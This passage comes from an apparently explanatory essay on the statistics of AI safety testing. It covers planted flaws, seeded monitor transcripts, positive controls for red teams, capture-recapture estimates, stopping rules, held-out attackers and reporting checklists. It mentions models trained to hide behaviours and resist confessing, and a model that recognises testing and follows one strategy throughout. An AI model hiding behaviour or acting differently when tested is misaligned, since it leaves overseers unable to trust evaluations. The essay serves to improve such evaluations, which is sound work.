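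Seeding also works for monitors. A developer could slip 200 transcripts of known misbehaviour into a monitor's input. If the monitor flags 150, it catches about 75% of misbehaviour of that kind. If the transcripts enter at the start of the pipeline, the test also shows whether the software loses any before they reach the monitor.

### Positive controls for red teams

An engineer can't plant a jailbreak in a model as easily as a bug in a program. Red teams therefore need a positive control. The developer gives the red team a system that others have already broken, allows the same time and access as in the real test, and records how often the team breaks it.

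Suppose ten independent teams attack the control and seven break it. A team therefore misses a weakness of this kind about 30% of the time. If one such team then finds nothing in a new system, the odds that the system is equally weak fall by a factor of at most 3.3 (1/0.3), assuming teams never break an acceptable system. If they break up to 20% of acceptable systems, the factor could be as low as 2.7 (0.8/0.3).

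Ten teams are also a small sample. The 95% interval for their success rate runs from 35% to 93%, and at 35% a clean result would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, even in the best case. The teams shouldn't know which system is the control, because they might try harder on it if they knew it had a weakness.

The choice of control can change the result a good deal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them with various tools. Its success varied greatly with how the models were trained. Behaviours implanted with synthetic documents were easier to find than those implanted with demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made behaviours harder still to find. A developer who chose only easy controls would therefore report an inflated detection rate. These models hide behaviours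 instead of resisting jailbreaks, so the detection rates don't carry over to red teaming. But the project shows that researchers can build dozens of controls of varying difficulty.

### Comparing what two teams find

Capture-recapture needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. In software, finding a flaw takes the place of catching an animal.

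Suppose Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B, working separately, finds 15. Ten flaws appear on both lists. Team B therefore found half of Team A's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws in the system, its 15 are half of 30:

total flaws = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 10), so if the estimated total is 30, about five remain unseen. That total depends heavily on the overlap. It would be about 38 if the teams had eight flaws in common, and 25 if they had 12.

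The formula assumes that both teams search the whole system independently. If they share notes, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. If Team A tests only file access and Team B tests mostly the network, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate, but a positive control can still show how much the campaign missed.

The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 18 easy flaws and two hard ones, and the two lists share about 16. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which is roughly how many different flaws the teams have already found. About 16 flaws remain, nearly all of them hard, but the estimate implies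 that almost none do. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws, so it mostly measures how thoroughly the teams searched for those.

Researchers have studied the method in software inspections, where people read a document or program to look for mistakes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which software professionals read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from each document's inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects. The table gives the median errors of three estimators.

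| What the estimator allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between inspectors or defects | −36% | −28% |
| Differences in the inspectors' ability | −45% | −34% |
| Differences in how hard defects are to find | −52% | −28% |

For a document with 20 defects, two inspectors would typically have produced an estimate of 10 to 13. Some other estimators came closer on average but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the study's standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme results.

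For four or more experienced inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a jackknife estimator, which allows for differences in difficulty. The simplest version, for k inspectors or teams, is

total flaws ≈ flaws found + (k − 1)/k × flaws that only one team found

If four teams find 25 different flaws, eight of which appear on only one team's list, the estimated total is 25 + ¾ × 8, or 31. As with the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, many one-off discoveries suggest that more flaws remain.

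Briand and colleagues tried raising every estimate by the average shortfall, using the jackknife with two inspectors. This improved the average, but the variance of the estimates rose by a factor of about 3.7, so any single estimate became less reliable. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that capture-recapture underestimates remaining faults, and reported better results with a correction based on experience.

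Applying these results to red teams is an extrapolation, but the bias is probably at least as large there, because some jailbreaks are public and others take specialists months to find. An estimate of five unseen flaws from two teams is therefore usually best read as at least five. Red teams also need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. In the NASA experiments, inspectors sometimes described the same defect differently, so two people had to merge the lists.

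### Deciding when to stop testing

For a release decision, the number of remaining flaws may matter less than how often users will encounter a new kind of failure. Testers can estimate that rate as they go, but if they recalculate an ordinary 95% bound after every test and stop the first time it looks low enough, the bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. It works like a gambler's bet that new kinds of failure now appear in fewer than, say, 1% of sessions. In a simplified version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01. If the true rate were 1% or more throughout, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting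 stake, so reaching it is good evidence that the rate has fallen below 1%.

This takes about 300 sessions in a row, close to the number the rule of three gives. But a single new kind of failure would wipe out 99% of the money, so the full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times. As a result, it usually needs more sessions, but it can recover from discoveries made early in the test.

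Li and colleagues tested their method on records of real coding-agent sessions, and it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing method adjusted for repeated checking. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers, and it holds only if the test tasks match real use or differ from it in a known way.

### Unfamiliar attackers and failures after release

Developers build safeguards against attacks they already know, so blocking those attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards will block new ones. A held-out attacker is a person, team or family of techniques that the developer keeps away from the people building the safeguards until the final test.

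Suppose the safeguards block 99% of attempts from 20 familiar families of attack but only 85% from five held-out families. The 85% is the better guide to how the safeguards will perform against a new technique, although five families are a small sample. The developer should report the result for each family separately, because the average could hide one very successful family. Kaur recommends publishing the gap between known and unfamiliar attacks and having independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access. Once the developer has studied a held-out attack and fixed the weakness, it needs a new held-out attack for the next test.

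Failures found after release provide another check. McConnell describes an invented product whose developers found 650 defects before releasing the first version. Users then reported 50 more, so testing had caught 650 of 700, or 93%. For the second version the figures were 400 and 75, so testing had caught 84%.

The developers have found 600 defects so far in the third version. At the earlier detection rates, between 46 and 113 would remain. But the testers have found only 31 of 50 planted defects, which suggests that about 370 remain, and a capture-recapture estimate gives 333. The earlier rates give a lower estimate because they describe finished testing, and testing of the third version is evidently far from finished. The example shows why a developer should use more than one method, though its figures are invented and so aren't evidence that the methods are accurate.

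AI developers can track escaped failures, including jailbreaks, misconfigured evaluations and gaps in a sandbox, in the same way. A fair comparison between versions needs the same length of time since release and similar amounts of use, because a newly released system has had little chance to fail. Attackers who keep their jailbreaks secret also make testing look better than it was. For each escaped failure, the developer should record which test should have caught it and why that test missed it.

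### What standards and rules require

Existing rules require different kinds of evidence, and none reduces safety to a single count. DO-178C, the main guidance for approving software in airliners, requires tests based on the software's requirements. Developers then measure how much of the code those tests run. According to LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis*, the standard requires 100% coverage of statements, decisions, or the conditions within decisions, depending on how critical the software is.

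The strictest kind of coverage requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. If a rule allows a write only when the path is inside the folder and the file is unlocked, three tests are enough, one where both conditions hold and one where each condition fails alone. A report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes coverage as a measure of how complete the requirements-based tests are. If those tests leave some code unexecuted, a requirement may be missing or the program may do something nobody asked for. Full coverage does not establish how often the program will fail.

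IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety functions such as emergency shutdowns, sets failure rates. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculates how many failure-free demands (occasions when the function has to act) would support each of the standard's four levels.

| Safety level | Chance of failure per demand must be below | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence |
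|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

By this measure, 20 successful shutdown drills would not support even the lowest level. For functions that run continuously, demonstrating level 4 at 95% confidence would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine. The standard applies these targets to the whole safety function and sets no explicit figure for that function's software.

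Like the rule of three, these figures assume that future use resembles past use. Ladkin describes developers who assured assessors that they had deliberately avoided making their software depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free operation with a good GPS signal would not have revealed the dependence.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* concentrates on the conditions for good testing. It says evaluators should get enough computing power, staff and access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra lasted three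 days, though the Code's figure also includes time to design the tests and analyse the results.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Developers must test safeguards under attack and monitor models after release. These requirements make testers more likely to find serious problems. But the evaluation rules set no minimum detection rate, so a developer could meet them without knowing how much its testers usually miss.

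### Reviewing a complete statement

Suppose the developer of an AI agent publishes this invented statement:

> Our platform passed all 4,200 tests with 92% code coverage, and we fuzz it through 38 targets. Red teamers spent 3,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. It gave no harmful response to any of 12,000 prompts. We are highly confident that the system is safe.

A reviewer could begin with this table:

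| Result | Claim it supports | Missing fact | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 tests, 92% coverage | The code passes the checks that its authors chose, and the tests run most of it | Whether the tests fail when the code is wrong | How many planted flaws do the tests catch in the code that enforces limits? |
| 38 fuzz targets | Fuzzers have 38 ways into the software | What each target treats as an error, and how long it has run | Does the fuzzer find an old permission bug when you put it back? |
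| 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak | These testers found no attack that met the definition | How often they break a system that is known to be weak | How many campaigns were independent, and how did they do on a positive control? |
| 12,000 clean prompts | Failures are rare on similar prompts | How alike the prompts are, and what the judge misses | How many families are there, and how often does the judge agree with people? |

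Suppose the developer answers all four questions. The platform has 50,000 lines of code, of which 2,000 enforce limits on the agent. The tests run most of those 2,000 lines but catch only 30 of the 50 simple flaws the developer plants in them. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 45% to 74%, so the tests would probably miss between about a quarter and just over half of similar mistakes.

Of the 38 fuzz targets, 36 look only for crashes and two check permissions. The developer reintroduces a permission bug from last year, and the relevant target finds it in 40 minutes. This is good evidence that the target can find that kind of bug, though one bug is a small sample. The other 36 targets provide almost no evidence about permissions.

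The 3,000 hours came from ten people who shared their notes, so they count as one campaign. The developer had run four similar campaigns against an older version with a known universal jailbreak, and only two of them found one. Finding none in the new campaign therefore lowers the odds that the new version is equally weak by a factor of two at most. A reviewer who started at even odds should still put the chance of that weakness at one in three or higher. If the 50% success rate is right, three more independent campaigns without a break could lower the original odds by a factor of 16 in total.

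The 12,000 prompts come from 400 families of 30. In an earlier model that failed some prompts, failures within a family had a correlation of 0.1, so the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The prompts are therefore equivalent to about 3,077 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. The bound would have been 0.025% if the reviewer had treated all 12,000 as independent, and 0.24% with a correlation of 0.3.

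The judge also matters here. If it catches only 80% of harmful responses, the 0.1% bound rises to about 0.12%.

The reviewer can now propose a statement that the evidence supports:

> On requests like those in our 400 prompt families, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is about 0.12%. One red-teaming campaign found no universal jailbreak, but of four similar campaigns on a system known to have one, only two found it. Our tests catch about 60% of simple flaws in the code that limits the agent.

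This statement is much less reassuring than the original, but the developer can use it to decide what to do next. Better tests of the 2,000 lines and more independent red teams would help far more than another 12,000 prompts from the same families.

### Why the four results don't multiply

The developer can't combine the four results by multiplying probabilities, because the methods mostly looked for different problems. No number of clean prompts would reveal a hole in the sandbox, for example. If the developer thinks each method leaves a 5% chance of a serious problem, multiplying the four chances gives about 6 in a million. That figure would be correct if all four methods had looked for the same problem and each had an independent 5% chance of missing it.

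If the system is safe only when all four parts work, and each part has a 5% chance of a serious problem, the chance of at least one serious problem is 18.5% when the problems are independent. It could be as high as 20% when they are not. The 5% figures would also need their own justification, because 92% coverage and 3,000 hours are not probabilities.

Different tests for the same failure may miss it for the same reason. Suppose red teaming and the prompt set each have a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of harmful response. If the misses are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If both also use the same judge, and there is a 5% chance that this judge can't recognise the harm at all, the chance that both miss it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Adding more tests with the same judge can't bring it below 5%.

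Kaur describes a similar limit for a model that recognises testing and follows one strategy throughout. Combining many tests then can't reveal more than that single strategy does. Safety engineers have long dealt with such common causes. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, treats protective layers as independent only if engineers can show that no common cause could defeat them together. To check for common causes, a reviewer can list the tests that might have caught each serious failure and note where they share a judge, an author or a list of scenarios.

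Results reinforce each other when separate methods estimate the same quantity. If the planted-flaw method gives an estimate of 15 genuine flaws in a system and the overlap between two teams' findings gives 30, the developer should plan for 30 until somebody explains the difference, because the overlap method usually underestimates.

### A short reporting checklist

Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries for each category of harm. The shorter list below also works for ordinary software. For every count behind a safety claim, the developer should report:

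1. the failure that the test looked for, and the exact version of the system
2. who did the testing, what access they had and how long they spent
3. what counts as one trial, how many trials were independent and how many failed
4. how the oracle decides, and how often it misses failures or raises false alarms
5. the upper bound on the failure rate, adjusted for related trials
6. the detection rate on planted flaws or a positive control, and how hard those were to find
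7. the results against attacks that the developer had not seen before
8. failures found after earlier releases, and why testing missed them
9. any judge, author or scenario list that the test shares with other evidence for the claim
10. the parts of the system and the kinds of use that nobody tested
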